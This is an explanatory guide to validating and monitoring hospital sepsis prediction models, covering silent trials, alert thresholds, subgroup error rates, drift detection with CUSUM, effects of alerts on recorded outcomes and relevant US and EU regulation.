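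Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method is biased in the model's favour. It does not count false alarms that septic patients had long before they became ill. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so there was less time for the model to raise a false alarm. The hourly method's results, however, depend on the chosen window and are harder to relate to a single patient's care. A hospital should report both, because the first shows how many patients the model ever finds and the second is closer to what a nurse experiences.

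Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm can mute the alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were correct remained low. A hospital should therefore include its muting rule when it calculates error rates.

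Tuttle and colleagues also reported errors by age at the threshold of 25.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |

The model missed nearly two-thirds of the youngest patients with sepsis, although it ranked patients by risk more accurately in that age group than in any other. The group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the model's sensitivity there could plausibly be from about 24% to 49%.

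Software updates can also change what a threshold means. Epic's first and second sepsis models use different formulas to produce a score of 6. Retraining the second model on local patients changes its scores again. The hospital should treat an update as a new model and check the threshold before the new scores reach staff.

### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model scores current patients, but the staff treating them don't see the scores. This lets the hospital measure errors on the kind of data the model will receive in use, before any alert affects care.

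**Before the trial starts**, the team fixes the model version, the threshold, the outcome definition and the limits the model has to meet. The trial's length depends on how many patients with the outcome it needs. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points, the team needs about 92 cases, or about 3,100 encounters if 3% of encounters involve sepsis. Estimating it to within five points takes about 12,300 encounters, and an equally precise estimate for a group that makes up a tenth of patients takes ten times that number. Yan and colleagues add that a longer prediction window lengthens the trial, because the team has to wait longer to see whether the outcome occurs.

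During the trial, the software saves a record each time it calculates a score. The record should contain the score, the time, the software version, every input the model received and when each one became available. It should also mark which inputs were missing and what the software inserted in their place. The team needs these details to reconstruct the calculation later. The software should also save a record for each patient it fails to score.

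Once outcomes are known, the team matches them to the saved scores and calculates the error rates, overall and by group. It compares these rates with those from past records. If the live model does worse, the team can recalculate the same patients' scores from the research database, as Ötles and colleagues did in Michigan. If the recalculated scores differ from the live ones, the data feed may be at fault. If they match, the patients or their care probably changed.

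In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran a silent trial at Stanford of 12 models that predict whether a blood test will be abnormal. For five weeks, the models ran each time a doctor ordered one of the tests. All 12 had a lower AUROC on live data than on past records, with drops of 0.01 to 0.08. For sodium, it fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

Corbin and colleagues suggest several causes: changes in patients, imperfect matching of inputs between the two databases, and inputs that had seemed available at prediction time but weren't. The models were more accurate when more inputs were available, so the researchers suggest withholding the score when too few are present. They also recommend basing the final decision to launch on the results of the silent trial. Computing for the trial cost less than $300, but the staff time needed to connect the data is a much larger commitment.

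**Clinicians then review individual cases.** They read the records of some flagged and some missed patients, at first without seeing the scores, and judge who was ill and whether an alert would have changed anything. This can reveal errors in the recorded outcome as well as in the model. The team should also estimate the workload. *Accelerating health system innovation*, which describes the process at Duke University's innovation institute, lists measures that include the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to evaluate each one.

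### A silent trial of the sepsis model

The Mass General Brigham study was a silent trial in nine hospitals. Dutta and colleagues trained the second Epic model on about 250,000 of the hospital system's own encounters from early 2023, then ran it from March to August 2024. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers did not change it during the trial. If a patient's oxygen supply was missing, the software recorded it as room air. The model's decision trees handled all other missing inputs directly.

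| Result at a threshold of 9, using Sepsis-3 | Value |
|---|---|
| Encounters flagged | 21.2% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% |
| False-positive rate | 19.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 3.4 hours |

The study's results work out at about 250 flagged patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 would have had sepsis. A comparison of AUROCs would still have favoured a launch, because the model's 0.89 was slightly better than the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported from its own test sites. The researchers checked AUROC every week and found no drift. They concluded that the many false positives might limit the model's usefulness unless hospitals chose the threshold carefully and aimed the alert at suitable patients.

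A team with these results could launch the model, retune it or stop. It might launch if nurses can quickly check 250 patients a day and the check does little harm. It should stop if the model has no net benefit at any threshold the clinicians consider reasonable, or if the model fails the limit set for an important group and the team can't correct the cause.

The team could retune the model by choosing a new threshold from the harm ratio or by using the model on fewer patients. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 18 gave the best statistical balance for patients admitted through the emergency department, with a sensitivity of 69.4% and a positive predictive value of 19.5%. However, a hospital can't apply this threshold to patients still in the emergency department, because it doesn't yet know which of them it will admit. It would have to choose the group using information available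 when the score is calculated, then test the new rule on fresh silent data.

### What to monitor after launch

After launch, the hospital should monitor inputs, scores, flags and errors. Input problems show up within hours, but reliable error rates can take months to establish. The table gives example limits for a hospital that expects about 30 flags a day and normally has no lactate result for 40% of patients.

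| What to monitor | How often | Example of a limit | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rate of each input | Daily | Lactate missing for more than 50% of patients | Laboratory feed and test codes |
| Patients with no score | Daily | More than 2% | Whether the software ran |
| Distribution of scores | Weekly | Median score or share near the threshold outside the silent-trial range | Input changes, then patient mix |
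| Flags per day | Daily | Fewer than 14 or more than 46 | Whether patients or inputs changed |
| Missed cases and false alarms by group | Monthly or quarterly | Whole confidence interval beyond the agreed limit | Recorded outcomes, then calibration by group |

The limits for flags are about three standard deviations from the mean if flags arrive independently. A hospital whose wards are much busier on some days should set the limits using its own silent trial. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because staff are likely to complain about too many alerts but may not notice when a broken feed stops them.

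The number of alerts can change quickly, as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic sepsis model at a constant threshold of 6. Before the pandemic, the model flagged about 9% of patients a day. Three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case, it flagged 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, partly because they had cancelled planned operations, but total alerts had still risen by 43%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained.

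The researchers didn't measure whether the extra alerts were correct, and many of the remaining patients really were sicker. Even so, a limit of 12% of patients a day would have triggered a review in the second week after the first case, when the share reached 15%. The hospital should decide in advance who can switch the alerts off and what staff will do without them.

A model can also become less accurate when staff record data more completely. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. In a 13-month silent test, its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in validation. The most predictive input was the reason for the appointment, and staff had entered "None Given" for about 13 to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019. By the time the hospital began acting on the predictions, that share had fallen to 5 or 6%. The types of appointment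 also changed, so the drop in missing reasons may explain only part of the fall in AUROC. Monitoring the share of missing reasons would have revealed the drop before the hospital had enough outcomes to measure accuracy.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that researchers widely recommend monitoring but have not agreed on which measures to use, how often to review them or what result should prompt action. It cites an earlier review in which 84% of implementation frameworks covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

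### Detecting a gradual change

A fixed limit works well for sudden failures but can miss a small, lasting change. Change-point detection adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to signal a change. Roy and colleagues included one such method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), in their audit tool KAISEN. They used it to monitor the gap in error rates between patients with public or no insurance and patients with commercial insurance.

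The tool calculates the gap, S, in each successive window of 1,200 patients. The gap is the difference in sensitivity or in false-positive rate, whichever is larger. The running total C is then

C now = max(0, C before + S − μ₀ − κ)

Here μ₀ is the average gap over the first eight windows, when the model is assumed to be working normally, and κ is an allowance for harmless variation, set at 0.005. The total, C, can't fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't hide a later problem. The tool raises an alarm when C reaches the limit h.

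If the gap is normally 5 percentage points and rises to 10, each window adds 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.045 to the total. With h at 0.15, the lowest value the tool allows, the alarm comes in the fourth window, when the total is 0.18. With h at 0.31, the average in Roy and colleagues' main test, it comes in the seventh, after 8,400 patients. A rule that reacted only to gaps above 12 points might never trigger an alarm.

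Lowering the limit h detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the delay before the tool detects a real change and the average number of windows between false alarms. In their simulations, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the random sample of patients than on the disease. They concluded that a limit tuned on one group of patients may not work for another, so a hospital should set h from its own data.

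Between 17 and 38% of the simulated patients had the disease. With sepsis in 3% of encounters, a window of 1,200 would contain about 36 cases, split between the insurance groups. The hospital would need 6,800 encounters per window to have as many cases as KAISEN's rarest disease. It should also keep the window size constant, because smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. For an uncommon outcome, CUSUM may be more practical for monitoring missing-data rates or flags per day, which provide much more data. An alarm about a subgroup gap should lead to a full audit, because CUSUM detects a change but doesn't identify its cause.

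### When alerts change the outcome data

Once staff act on alerts, the recorded outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and the model flags 80 of them along with 120 others. Staff treat all 200 flagged patients, and treatment prevents 40 of the 80 deteriorations.

| Measure | Without treatment | As recorded after treatment |
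|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The model looks worse because it helped patients. If developers retrained it on these records, it would assign lower risk to patients like those it flagged, and might stop flagging them. Corbin and colleagues warn that updating a model this way can do more harm than good.

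Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The Sepsis-3 criteria count an infection as suspected only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. A nurse who receives an alert may arrange both. If the patient has organ dysfunction from another cause, the record will then show sepsis. Had the model run without showing its alerts to staff, the same prediction would have counted as a false alarm.

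Wong and colleagues faced this problem in the four-system study because the alerts were live throughout. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed since the new model replaced the old one, which is reassuring but not conclusive. The old model's alerts could already have influenced the records, and the total could also have stayed the same if flagged patients were diagnosed more often and others less often.

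Random assignment gives the clearest answer. If the software withholds a random tenth of alerts, the outcomes of those patients show what happens without an alert. In the example, it would withhold 20 of the 200 alerts, and about eight of those 20 patients would deteriorate. Counting each of the eight ten times gives an estimate of 80 for all 200 alerts, which matches the true number. Corbin and colleagues built this option into their software. An ethics committee may reasonably refuse it for sepsis, where a missed alert could be fatal, but withholding alerts may be acceptable when nobody knows whether they help.

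Without random assignment, the hospital can keep the silent trial as its baseline and watch measures that treatment affects less, such as how often inputs are missing and early scores. It can also track measures like deaths and time to antibiotics for all patients, flagged or not. These are closer to what the hospital wants to improve, although they don't show how accurate the model is.

### Reporting standards and regulation

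TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline and sets no minimum performance. It covers the threshold and unavailable inputs, and under it, authors should also explain how they handled missing data and report performance, with confidence intervals, for important groups of patients. Both 2026 studies in *JAMA Network Open* followed it, but their main comparisons by race and sex used AUROC and similar measures rather than the share of sepsis cases missed at a threshold, which a hospital most needs.

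PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a prediction study is likely to be biased. It covers the choice of patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis, including how the study handled missing data. It gives more attention to fairness than the original PROBAST, which Patel and colleagues used, but it doesn't prescribe a threshold or an acceptable gap between groups. A hospital can use it to decide how far to trust a published validation before starting its own.

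In the United States, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required certified record software since January 2025 to give users information about the predictive tools its developer supplies, including their inputs, how the developer tested them, and measures of their validity and fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements. Since May 2025, an anti-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Neither rule sets a decision threshold or a maximum rate of missing inputs.

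Some models also count as medical devices. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration published guidance that classed as devices software that analyses patient data to warn of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026.

The European Union's AI Act treats medical software as high-risk if it needs an outside safety assessment under the EU's medical device law. Developers must examine their data for gaps and possible bias, and their instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Hospitals must monitor the system and, where they control the inputs, make sure these are relevant and sufficiently representative. Like the American rules, the Act leaves the choice of threshold to the developer and the hospital. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027 for medical devices,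 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. A hospital should confirm which American or European requirements apply on its launch date, and again when it updates the model.
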